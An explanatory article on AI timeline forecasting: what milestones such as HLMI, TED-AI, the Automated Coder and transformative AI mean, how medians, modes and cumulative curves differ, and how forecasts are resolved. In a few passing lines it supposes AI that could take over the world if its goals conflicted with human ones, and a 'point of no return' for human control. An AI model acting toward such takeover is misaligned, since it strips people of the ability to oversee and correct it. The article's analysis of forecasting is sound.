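# AI timelines: which milestone a forecast refers to, and why the 50 percent date is the one quoted

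## What an AI timeline is

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some milestone. People most often have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across a wide range of cognitive work, though there is no agreed exact threshold. The term is also used more broadly. The *AI timelines portal* from AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, defines it as the time remaining before "advanced AI of some sort" exists. *AI Timelines*, a reference entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, includes forecasts of when AI will beat a given benchmark or when researchers will be able to simulate the intelligence of a mouse. The entry treats "takeoff", the speed of progress after human-level AI exists, as a separate question.

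Strictly speaking, a timeline is a probability distribution that shows how likely a person or group thinks the milestone is to arrive at each possible date. In conversation, people usually reduce it to one number.

### "I have a two-year AGI timeline"

This remark doesn't specify which event the speaker would count as AGI, or which point on the speaker's probability distribution "two years" marks. That could be the date by which AGI is more likely than not to have arrived, the single most likely date, some kind of average, or the earliest date the speaker takes seriously. The speaker has presumably also made unstated assumptions about the intervening two years, for instance that no government slows the work down.

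Public statements often have the same gaps. In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, told *The Wall Street Journal Magazine* that AGI could be two to three years away. His previous range was three to five years, and in December 2025 it was five to ten, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reports that he uses AGI to mean human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) describes a test he proposed, which is whether an AI could reach Einstein's discoveries of 1905 using only what people knew by 1901. It seems possible for an AI to do most office work well and fail that test, so the two descriptions may refer to events some years apart. Neither Tom's Guide nor Exame reports a probability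 for the two-to-three-year range, or any condition on it. Tom's Guide also notes that Hassabis has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take the technology more seriously, which makes the range even harder to read as a forecast.

Some newspapers have misreported changes in AI timelines by confusing a forecast's most likely year with its median. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast AI progress. The year in the title was the group's mode, the year it thought most likely. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors, already had a later median of 2028, the date by which he gave AGI an even chance of arriving. When the group released a new model some months later, the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* compared the old mode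 with new median figures. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* tries to correct this mistake. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to December 2030, a delay about a year shorter than the one a reader gets by counting from 2027. The group accepts part of the blame because it had not reported its old medians very prominently. Eli Lifland, another of the scenario's authors, was relaxed about the distinction in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He said the team wrote down what it thought most likely, and that for timelines "we could debate about whether that means the median or the mode".

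The assumptions are the easiest part of a timeline to leave out, because a forecaster may not notice they are missing. The AI Futures Project publishes full distributions and the model behind them, yet it admitted in its second-quarter update of 2026 that it had not been clear about what it was forecasting. Its supplementary materials implied that the forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, such as government intervention, but some of the forecasters explicitly assumed there would be none. The group's forecasts are now conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible.

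Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, lists fourteen ways people go wrong about timelines, including a mistake similar to each of these gaps. In the 2026 interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he mentions using the same words to forecast very different things, taking in point estimates but discarding the error bars, and forecasting what could happen instead of what will.

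Forecasters who specify the same event and probability may still disagree, but it is clearer what they disagree about. In 2023, three forecasters gave their median estimates of when AI could automate 99 percent of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. *AI Timelines*, a discussion with the same title as the LessWrong entry, records medians of 4 years for Kokotajlo, 13 for Ajeya Cotra and 40 for Ege Erdil. Since all three gave medians for the same event, differences in terminology can't easily explain the 36-year gap.

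### A distribution over dates

A forecaster could divide a hundred counters, each worth one percent of probability, among boxes that each represent a coming year. She puts more counters in the years when she thinks the milestone is more likely to arrive. If she thinks it may never arrive, she leaves some counters out of the boxes. The arrangement of counters is her probability distribution.

If she adds up the counters along the row, starting from the present, the running total at any date is the probability that the milestone has arrived by then. A graph of that total against time is called the cumulative distribution, or cumulative curve. It starts at zero and never goes down, because a milestone that has arrived by 2035 has also arrived by 2036. It is steep in the years that hold many counters and flatter in the years that hold few. If she kept some counters for "never", it levels off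 below 100 percent.

The usual summary terms describe the forecaster's probabilities for when the milestone will happen. The 10 percent date is the date by which she thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it will have happened. The 50 percent date, also called the median, and the 90 percent date are defined the same way. The mode is the single most likely year. The mean is the average of all the possible dates, weighted by their probabilities, and it has no finite value if she thinks there is any chance that the milestone never happens.

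Forecasters often call the period between the 10 percent date and the 90 percent date the 80 percent interval. This leaves a 10 percent chance that the event comes earlier and a 10 percent chance that it comes later.

### An invented forecast

Suppose a forecaster has named her milestone and her assumptions, and that her waiting time from today follows a lognormal distribution with a median of 10 years and a spread parameter of 0.8. "Lognormal" means that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, so she thinks the wait is as likely to be under 5 years (half the median) as over 20 (double it). This shape suits waiting times, which cannot be negative but can be very long.

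In symbols, the waiting time is

T = 10 × e^(0.8 × Z)

where Z is a standard bell-curve variable, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Such a variable falls below −1.28 one time in ten, below 0 half the time, and below +1.28 nine times in ten. Putting those three values into the formula gives the three dates:

- 10 percent date: 10 × e^(−1.03) = 3.6 years away
- 50 percent date: 10 × e^0 = 10 years away
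- 90 percent date: 10 × e^(1.03) = 27.9 years away

The early date lies 6.4 years before the median and the late one 17.9 years after it. That lopsidedness is what people mean when they call a timeline skewed, or speak of its long late tail. A few more points give the cumulative curve:

| Years from now | Probability that the milestone has arrived |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2% |
| 3.6 | 10% |
| 5 | 19% |
| 10 | 50% |
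| 15 | 69% |
| 20 | 81% |
| 27.9 | 90% |
| 50 | 98% |

Reading across from 10 percent on the vertical axis to the curve, then down to the time axis, gives the 10 percent date, 3.6 years from now. Reading up from five years on the time axis to the curve, then across, gives the chance that the milestone arrives within five years, 19 percent. The formula gives the same result, because the logarithm of 5/10, divided by 0.8, is −0.87, and Z falls below −0.87 about 19 percent of the time. The chance that the milestone arrives between two dates is the difference between the curve's values at those dates. For the period between five and ten years from now, it is 50 minus 19, or 31 percent.

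The mode of this forecast is 5.3 years away and the mean is 13.8. The forecaster thinks there is only a 21 percent chance that the milestone will arrive by the mode. Even the most likely single year, the sixth from now, holds only about 7 percent of the probability. She could call this a five-year, ten-year or fourteen-year timeline, depending on whether she used the mode, the median or the mean.

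The same arithmetic shows that the two-year remark leaves the even-chance date unclear. With the spread still at 0.8, the even-chance date is two years away if the speaker meant the median and 3.8 years away if the speaker meant the mode. If the speaker meant the 10 percent date, a date worth worrying about but not betting on, the even-chance date is 5.6 years away.

Published forecasts have much the same shape. In *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 Forethought essay, Ord describes Kokotajlo's distribution for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The mode is 2028, with a 27 percent chance of arrival by then. The median is 2030, and the 80 percent interval runs from 2027 to after 2050. Ord also divides the distribution by American presidential term, with 28 percent in the current term, 35 percent in the next, 13 percent in the one after that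 and 24 percent later. The cumulative chance is therefore 28 percent by the end of the current term, 63 percent by the end of the next and 76 percent by the end of the third.

The invented forecast is narrower than Ord's. Its 80 percent interval covers about 24 years, while his runs from 3 to 100 years away, with a median of 2038. His forecast in the Forethought essay is for transformative AI, which he loosely defines as AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with human ones, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

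### Who publishes timelines, and who uses them

In 2023 Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed ten of the better-known forecasts and listed the probability each gave for certain years and the year each gave for certain probabilities. The entry for Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, drew on 314 forecasters as of October 2022. It put the chance of AGI at 29 percent by 2030 and 63 percent by 2050, with a 10 percent date of 2025, a median of 2039 and a 90 percent date of 2193. These figures are now out of date, but they show how much more information the full set of figures gives than the median alone. Epoch AI interpolated some entries in the review because not every forecaster had published enough of the curve, and it warned that the forecasts did not all define the milestone in the same way.

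Surveys of researchers are another source. For the 2022 survey in the same review, AI Impacts wrote to 4,271 people who had published at leading AI conferences, and 738 (17 percent) replied. It is unclear whether people who expected early dates were more likely to reply.

Modelling groups build a model of the inputs to AI progress, such as computing power, and use it to calculate a probability distribution over dates, which they may then adjust by judgement. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The Automated Coder is the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This forecast included the event and the point on the distribution, but the group didn't state the assumption behind it until a quarter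 later.

Company heads mostly speak in ranges of years, though their remarks sometimes reveal more of the probability curve than they seem to. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was most likely to come in 2026 or 2027. A month later, as Forethought records, he described a similar level of AI as possible by those years and "almost certainly no later than 2030". The first remark sounds like the mode of his forecast, and the second adds a late bound, at or beyond his 90 percent date. A listener can use the two to sketch a rough distribution.

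Governments use timelines, or should, to decide how much to prepare for an early arrival while still building institutions that take years to mature. Individuals use them to choose careers and projects. Ord reckons that a book takes about five years from plan to real influence, and he sees about a one-in-five chance that transformative AI will arrive within that time, making the book too late. The invented forecast gives almost the same probability. But in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* he argues that a five-year project can lose 20 or even 50 percent of its expected value to an early arrival and still be the better choice, if it would otherwise do ten times as much good as the quick alternative. For that calculation he needs the probability of arrival within five years, which his median of 2038 does not provide.

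## The milestones that forecasts name

Ord's one-in-five chance is for transformative AI as he defines it, and he would have given a different number for another milestone. Forecasters also sometimes switch milestones between forecasts. The AI Futures Project has put Kokotajlo's past AGI forecasts into a single series. In early 2020 he gave a 40 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040, which the project reads as a median of about 2050. That November he gave an even chance by 2030, but this was for what he calls the "point of no return", the time when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. He thinks this could come before anyone has built very advanced AI. Part of the twenty-year drop may therefore come from the change of milestone, and the series doesn't show how much.

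Most definitions of advanced AI compare a machine with people doing some range of work. A complete definition specifies which people the machine must match, how much of their work it must be able to do, whether that includes physical work, and how reliable and cheap the machine must be. It also specifies whether the event is the machine's existence, its widespread use or its effect on the economy. Authors often leave one or more of these open.

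### Which people, and how much of their work

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed four groups of AI experts in 2012 and 2013. They avoided "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity" because such terms would have tied the questionnaire to particular groups and opinions, and they found "human-level" too elusive. They coined "high-level machine intelligence", or HLMI, for a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". One expert wrote back that they couldn't say what a typical human was, and needed some convincing before they would answer. The objection has some force, because a typical human can't perform surgery, so a robot that performed it very badly would still meet the literal standard for that profession. Müller and Bostrom presumably meant a typical member of the profession.

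They wrote that, in hindsight, it might have been better to specify whether "most" meant most professions or the professions that most working people do. If a country has 100 professions and the ten largest employ 60 percent of all workers, a machine that could do only those ten would cover most workers but only a tenth of the professions. A machine that could do only the other ninety would cover just 40 percent of the workers.

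The AI Impacts surveys use the same name for a much harder milestone. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which reports the 2023 survey, defines HLMI as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This definition uses "every" instead of "most" and "better" instead of "at least as well", and it adds the requirement that machines be cheaper.

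The shared name "HLMI" makes it easy to confuse one survey's definition with another's. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, attributes Müller and Bostrom's wording to the AI Impacts survey. Language models drafted most of the RAND text, although its authors describe several rounds of checking. Readers need to know which survey a date for "HLMI" came from to tell which definition it uses.

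Other forecasters compare AI with more accomplished people. The AI Futures Project's top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) has to match the best human experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI by comparison with professionals at the 90th percentile. Samotsvety, a forecasting team whose work Epoch AI reviewed, forecast a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test against someone in the top 5 percent of people who can consult experts. In a Turing test, a judge converses with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. In an adversarial one, the judge tries as hard as possible to expose the machine.

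The amount of work a milestone covers can matter at least as much as the choice of people. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Tom Davidson tracks the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily perform, weighted by their economic value in 2022. His best guess is that AGI, which could do all of them, needs 10,000 times as much effective compute (training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms) as AI that can do 20 percent. If he is even roughly right, a phrase like "a large part of cognitive work" could describe systems with very different training requirements.

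Davidson's use of 2022 values also fixes the year whose work counts. Without a fixed year, the target can move, because people may take up new jobs that machines can't yet do, and programmers who use AI get faster, which makes them harder to match. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) therefore compares the Automated Coder with a team of human coders who have no AI help, and it requires the TED-AI to do present-day jobs. A machine could meet such a standard while many people still had jobs, because those jobs could be new ones.

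### Physical work, reliability and cost

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Much valuable work is physical, such as building, nursing and driving. As Sarma and colleagues point out, the definition doesn't specify which tasks qualify or what "most" means, so it's unclear how much physical work an AGI would have to do. This affects the forecast date, because a milestone that includes physical work depends on progress in robotics as well as software.

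The AI Impacts surveys contain a second general milestone, full automation of labor (FAOL), in which physical work is hard to ignore. Grace and colleagues told respondents that an occupation becomes fully automatable when "machines could be built" that do it, unaided, better and more cheaply than people. FAOL arrives when this is true of all occupations. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation that they thought would be among the last to become fully automatable. The HLMI question had no such preliminary questions, but it included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, which the FAOL question lacked.

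Both questions exclude work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and both include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". Respondents' median dates for FAOL are more than sixty years later than those for the other milestone, even though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks and the two milestones ought to arrive close together. Grace and colleagues don't know why. One of their suggestions is that people picture physical work when they think about automating occupations, but not when they think about tasks.

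Hardly any general definitions specify a success rate. "Better than human workers" seems to imply that the machine's mistakes are no worse overall than a person's, but "can carry out" could describe a machine that sometimes does the job well and sometimes ruins it.

Definitions differ more on cost. The AI Impacts definition of HLMI requires machines to be cheaper than human labour, while OpenAI's charter sets no cost limit. A machine that matched an excellent lawyer but needed an entire data centre to do so would meet some definitions but be economically irrelevant.

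The AI Futures Project sets limits on computing power instead of money. An Automated Coder must be able to replace a company's coders using no more than 5 percent of the company's compute. A TED-AI, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, must be able to automate 95 percent of the remote jobs in the United States. There may not be enough chips to do all these jobs at once, so it only has to be able to do any tenth of them at a time, using half of the country's AI-relevant compute.

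The main definitions compare as follows. There is no column for reliability because none of them includes a success rate.

| Milestone | Compared with | How much work | Physical work | Cost limit | What must happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, Müller and Bostrom | A typical human | Most professions | Not excluded | None | The machine exists |
| HLMI, Grace and colleagues | Human workers | Every task | Not excluded | Cheaper than workers | It is feasible |
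| FAOL, Grace and colleagues | Human workers | Every occupation | Included | Cheaper than workers | Machines could be built |
| AGI, OpenAI | Humans | Most economically valuable work | Unclear | None | Unclear, probably that the systems exist |
| Automated Coder, AI Futures Project | A company's coders without AI | All coding | Excluded | 5% of the company's compute | The AI could replace the coders |
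| TED-AI, AI Futures Project | Top human experts | Virtually all cognitive tasks; 95% of US remote jobs | Excluded | Half of US AI compute for a tenth of those jobs | The AI could do the jobs after three months' preparation |
| Transformative AI, Karnofsky's short definition | Nobody | No fixed share | Not specified | None | A transition on the scale of the industrial revolution |
| Transformative AI, Cotra's growth version | Nobody | Enough to speed up world growth tenfold | Not specified | Profitable to use | Growth would speed up if people used it wherever it paid |

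Some researchers prefer a scale to a single threshold. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework, as Sarma and colleagues describe it, includes an axis for how autonomously a system operates. A forecast based on such a framework has to specify a level, because "AGI" alone could refer to several.

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues measure AI systems against the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult and give the result as a percentage. They adapt human psychological tests to cover ten domains, including reasoning, memory and perception. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent. The remaining points may be harder to get, so extending a line through those two scores may not give the year in which a system reaches 100 percent. Sarma and colleagues report that the systems' abilities are very uneven, with critical weaknesses in basic areas such as long-term memory, so a system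 could do very well in most of the domains and still be unable to remember last week's work.

### Why forecasters choose different targets

The AI Futures Project has mostly abandoned the term AGI, and uses it only as a loose label for a group of milestones. It is mainly interested in whether AI will speed up its own development. The two skills it tracks are coding and "research taste", which means choosing good research directions, picking the right experiments and learning from them. Once an Automated Coder exists, a company can run experiments faster, but people still have to decide which ones are worth running. A Superhuman AI Researcher also matches the best human researcher's taste, which makes human researchers obsolete. From then on, progress depends on how quickly AI can improve itself. The project forecasts these milestones because it expects the process of AI development to change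 at each one.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has a similar target but doesn't separate coding from research taste. METR is a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The forecast covers the time until AI can do nearly all the work of AI research, but not how fast AI might progress afterwards.

These are sensible milestones for studying self-improvement, but they measure general ability poorly, because an AI that runs a laboratory's experiments might be a mediocre lawyer. The AI Futures Project calls its conversion from research ability to general ability very rough, so its dates for the Automated Coder are probably more reliable than its dates for TED-AI.

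In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, was about to make the risks from advanced AI a priority and had to explain which kind of AI it meant. Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), written for the organisation, briefly defines this as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition suits a funder that cares about large effects, because it identifies the AI by its effects, however it works and whether or not it resembles a person.

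The disadvantage is that nobody knows exactly what would count as transformative AI. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) makes this complaint about several definitions. Karnofsky had given examples of advances that might qualify, such as AI that outperforms people in a wide array of jobs, but it was still far from obvious what it would mean for them to cause a change comparable to the industrial revolution. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Luke Muehlhauser, also of Open Philanthropy, conceded that the short definition wasn't working very well and that most people who come across it misunderstand it, which he found understandable.

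Karnofsky saw that the short definition left a lot of room for judgement, so he added a more detailed one in *Some background on Open Philanthropy's views* (2016). One way to meet it is with AI that could do enough scientific research, unaided, to drive such a transition. He stresses "could" because human scientists might still work with the AI to get faster results. Another way is with AI that can do the tasks that made up the majority of full-time jobs in 2016. The detailed definition is easier to check, but unlike the short one, it describes AI's abilities rather than its effects on the world.

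Later writers tried to measure the effects by economic growth. Ajeya Cotra's version is software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it wherever it was profitable. Kokotajlo quotes and criticises this version in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*. Another version is AI that could double the economy in four years if deployed.

Cotra's version sets the higher bar. If the world economy normally grows by 3 percent a year, a tenfold acceleration means 30 percent a year, and the economy doubles in about 2.6 years. The other version, doubling in four years, requires growth of only about 19 percent. At the normal 3 percent, doubling takes more than 23 years. Both versions depend on how much growth there would be if firms adopted the AI fully, so AI could qualify without anyone having seen that growth. Someone would have to estimate it,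 and economists could argue about the estimate for a long time.

Kokotajlo objects that growth is the wrong thing to watch for anyone worried about catastrophe, who needs to know how long people still have to reduce the danger. He therefore used the point of no return. An AI system could take people past that point when a company deploys it, when its training finishes, or even earlier, without any change in world output. In a later review of his essay, Kokotajlo wrote that the point of no return could come well before or well after growth accelerates, but will probably come before. If it does, anyone who waits for growth to accelerate before acting will act too late.

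People may not notice when Kokotajlo's preferred milestone happens. They might still be holding conferences on AI risk a year after they had lost the power to do anything about it, and two well-informed observers could disagree about whether the moment had passed. Economic growth is easier to check because there are official statistics for it. Kokotajlo's milestone is therefore a bad one for scoring forecasts, though it is useful for deciding how urgently to work.

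OpenAI's definition is part of a mission statement, but it also has a practical use. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI would have to judge whether a rival's 50 percent date was less than two years away, using a definition that depends on the word "most". heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the principles Sam Altman published in 2026 focus less on future AGI and more on the present.

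Sarma and colleagues mention two targets set by researchers who care mainly about science. The Nobel Turing Challenge aims for an AI that makes discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, and FutureHouse, a nonprofit, aims to build an "AI Scientist" that can generate hypotheses and direct experiments. Sarma and colleagues' working definition of AGI is close to OpenAI's but leaves out autonomy, because they wanted to emphasise performance on measurable tasks. They warn that AI may meet an economic definition without pursuing goals independently, the behaviour that raises many of the safety concerns. Dangerous abilities in cybersecurity or biology could also arrive before AGI, however it is defined, so a security official can't use a date for AGI to work out how long there is to prepare for them.

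### Capability, deployment and social change

Sarma and colleagues divide the arrival of a technology like AGI into three stages. The first comes when an AI system gains the capability, probably inside the company that built it. The second, deployment, comes when the capability is part of widely used products or ways of working. The third, societal transformation, begins when the technology measurably affects things such as productivity, jobs or national security on a significant scale.

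AI researchers usually forecast when a capability will exist, while economists usually forecast its economic effects. In an example from RAND, a researcher predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist predicts no major impact on labour until 2045. Both may be right, because companies could build the AI in 2030 and then spend fifteen years working out how to use it, getting legal permission and reorganising their staff.

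Fifteen years would be quick compared with electricity. Sarma and colleagues cite research showing that productivity rose across American manufacturing two to four decades after factories first adopted electric power. They also give reasons to expect AI to spread faster. Companies can distribute software almost instantly, ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launch, and a sufficiently capable AI might help deploy itself.

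The ChatGPT figure is weaker evidence than it looks. It shows that people can start using a product quickly, but the long delay with electricity came after factories had begun to adopt it. Rebuilding a business around a new technology takes much longer than opening an account. The possibility that AI will help with the rebuilding is more interesting, though it's hard to predict how much difference it would make.

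The three stages don't explain every disagreement. If the economist in the example thinks that AGI won't exist until 2040, the two do disagree, and the difference in milestones hides it. Asking each of them for both dates would show whether this is the case. Sarma and colleagues accept that a good deal of disagreement remains even after the stages are separated. People with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

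Some milestones are hard to assign to a stage. One of Karnofsky's two definitions of transformative AI describes a capability and the other describes its effects, and AI able to do most of the jobs of 2016 might exist for years before it transformed anything. FAOL may come before the capability exists, because it only requires that machines could be built. For the narrower tasks in the same survey, Grace and colleagues explained that "feasible" meant one of the best-resourced labs could do the task in less than a year if it chose to, so a task could be feasible without any lab ever doing it.

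Grace and colleagues suspect that some respondents took FAOL to require the actual adoption of AI, despite the instruction. The RAND paper makes the same mistake when it describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. If many respondents read the question that way, the survey's FAOL date is partly a forecast of adoption, which may be one reason it is so late.

The right stage to watch depends on the decision. Sarma and colleagues argue that safety and security measures should be based on what AI systems can do, because a dangerous system can do harm before many people have access to it. Policies on jobs and education can wait for evidence from the economy, which takes longer to appear. In RAND exercises in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

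The earliest stage is the hardest for outsiders to see. A company may keep a system to itself for legal or strategic reasons. Even its own staff may struggle to tell what the system can do, since good results on narrow tests don't prove broad ability in the real world. Some people therefore suggest a threshold based on the computing power used in training, which officials can try to measure. Sarma and colleagues think this is too crude to be more than a supplement, because the same computing power can produce systems of different ability and companies can design systems to avoid the threshold.

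### Success rates and probabilities of arrival

Forecasts about AI often contain two percentages that are easy to mix up, the chance that a milestone will arrive and the success rate of a system that has already been tested. METR measures AI systems by their "time horizon", which is the length of task a system can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. A 50 percent time horizon of five hours, roughly what METR found for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, means that the system succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person five hours.

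In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when an AI model would achieve 80 percent success on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert gave a 50 percent chance that this would happen by 2030. The 80 percent is the success rate a model must reach, and the 50 percent is the expert's estimate of the chance that one will do so by then. The median date was 2028 among superforecasters, who have very good forecasting records, and 2037 among members of the public.

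Changing the success rate changes the milestone. Suppose, for illustration, that a model is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in each hour of a task, and that it succeeds half the time on eight-hour tasks. Its chance of finishing a task of t hours is then

0.5^(t/8)

Suppose a model succeeds at half of eight-hour tasks and is equally likely to fail at any point while working. It would then succeed at 80 percent of tasks that take about 2.6 hours and 99 percent of tasks that take about seven minutes. On the same assumption, a model that succeeded 80 percent of the time at eight hours would have a 50 percent horizon of about 25 hours. Real models needn't follow this curve, but "AI that can do a day's work" could still describe either a system that employers would trust to work on its own or one that fails half the time.

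Choosing a different probability changes the forecast date but not the milestone. An expert who gives a 50 percent chance that a model will meet the 80 percent standard by 2030 will give a later date, perhaps much later, for a 90 percent chance of meeting the same standard. If a model meets the standard in 2029, the probability that the milestone has been reached becomes 100 percent, even though the model still fails one task in five.

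Someone can combine the two figures to estimate how likely the best model of 2030 is to complete an eight-hour task picked at random from the test. There is a 50 percent chance that the model meets the standard and succeeds at least 80 percent of the time. If a model that falls short would still succeed 60 percent of the time, the overall chance of success is at least 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 70 percent.

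The experts' date of 2030 may be too late. When the survey opened, the longest 80 percent horizon METR had measured was an hour and a half. By 8 May, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos had reached three hours and six minutes. The panel's medians for the end of the year were between three and four hours. In April, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo estimated METR's horizons were doubling every four months. At that rate, the horizon would reach eight hours in about five and a half months, before the end of 2026, though the trend could slow down.

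Even a reliable eight-hour horizon wouldn't be a general milestone, because METR's tasks are software tasks and forecasters still have to decide what horizon corresponds to a milestone such as an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's median estimate of the 80 percent horizon required for an Automated Coder was three years of human work until the spring of 2026, when he cut it to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. METR's own modelling note includes the suspicion that time horizon is too poorly defined to determine a quantity its forecast needs. By August, the AI Futures Project thought it unclear whether any finite horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder.

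The project now gives more weight to "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift is 2 today, that it will be 20 when an Automated Coder arrives, and that the excess over 1 doubles every five months. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Starting from August 2026, the Automated Coder would then arrive in the spring of 2028.

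The endpoint is clearer than it was with time horizons, but the starting point is disputed. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR believed was too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees, who may be biased the other way, reported an average of about 4. With Kokotajlo's other numbers unchanged, the Automated Coder is about 33 months away if the uplift starts at 1.2 and about 13 months away if it starts at 4.

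## Making a milestone precise enough to settle

Once forecasters have chosen a milestone, they have to word it so that people can later agree on whether it has happened. Decision analysts, who study how to choose well under uncertainty, check such wording with the clairvoyance test. They imagine a clairvoyant who knows every future fact but has no views on what words ought to mean. The wording passes if she could say whether the event happened without asking what the forecaster meant.

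"AGI by 2030" is too vague to settle. Even a clairvoyant who knew what every AI system will be able to do on every day until then would have to ask which of those abilities amount to AGI. She would also need to know whether a system counts if it is never released, how often it may fail, and whether several models working together count as one system. "By 2030" is also unclear, because it could mean before the year begins or before it ends. Two people could agree about everything that is going to happen and still give this forecast very different probabilities.

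By contrast, the clairvoyant can settle the forecast "METR will publish an 80 percent time horizon of at least eight hours for some AI model before 1 January 2031" just by looking for the publication. She might want to know what happens if METR later corrects the figure, but one more sentence in the forecast would cover that.

A milestone's wording can pass the test and still be useless for scoring forecasts. The clairvoyant could say whether some company will secretly train a model that outperforms all its engineers, but nobody outside the company could. Forecasters therefore also need resolution criteria, which are written rules for deciding whether and when an event has happened, based on evidence that other people can get. For AGI, people have tried using lists of tests, one philosopher's judgment, a panel vote and a commercial contract.

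### A checklist of tests

Metaculus has two long-running questions about general AI, each with four conditions that a single system must meet. The easier one is now about "weakly general AI". An early version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, had the same kind of checklist but used the name AGI, although its author thought the standard was "arguably somewhat lower" than in a related question.

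| Question | Condition | How it looks in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a text-only contest | Probably met |
| Weakly general AI | Score 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to | Met |
| Weakly general AI | Reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Score met, training limit hard to check |
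| Weakly general AI | Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play | Apparently not yet met |
| First general AI system | Reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio | Unclear |
| First general AI system | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or an equivalent, from written instructions | Apparently not yet met |
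| First general AI system | Average 90% on a large set of exam questions compiled by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues | Met |
| First general AI system | Solve 90% of the interview-level problems in the APPS programming benchmark at the first attempt | Probably within reach |

According to Blockchain News, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, said in February 2026 that every condition of the weaker question had been met except the Atari game. That seems about right, but the SAT condition is hard for the people settling the question to check, even though a clairvoyant could do it easily. AI companies train their models on much of the public internet, which includes old exam papers, and they rarely publish a list of what they used. A model could answer every question correctly and still break the limit on training data without anyone outside the company knowing.

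The Atari condition may be met soon. OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, a foundation that builds tests of general intelligence, reports that the model needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of the levels in unfamiliar games that came without instructions. Those games are turn-based, though, whereas *Montezuma's Revenge* depends on timing. It's also debatable whether a model that has read guides to the game counts as learning it in 100 hours.

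Neither question seems to have resolved. Metaculus still listed both in July 2026, with median dates of 2028 and 2032, but it has renamed the weaker question and relaxed the exam condition in the stronger one. *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the stronger question on the prediction market Manifold, has an older clause that requires at least 75 percent in every subject as well as 90 percent on average. By March 2026 the Metaculus question required only the average, according to the copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*. There is a case for the change, since a faulty answer key in one subject could have kept the question open however good AI became. But the same graph shows forecasts from before and after the change, which are for slightly different events.

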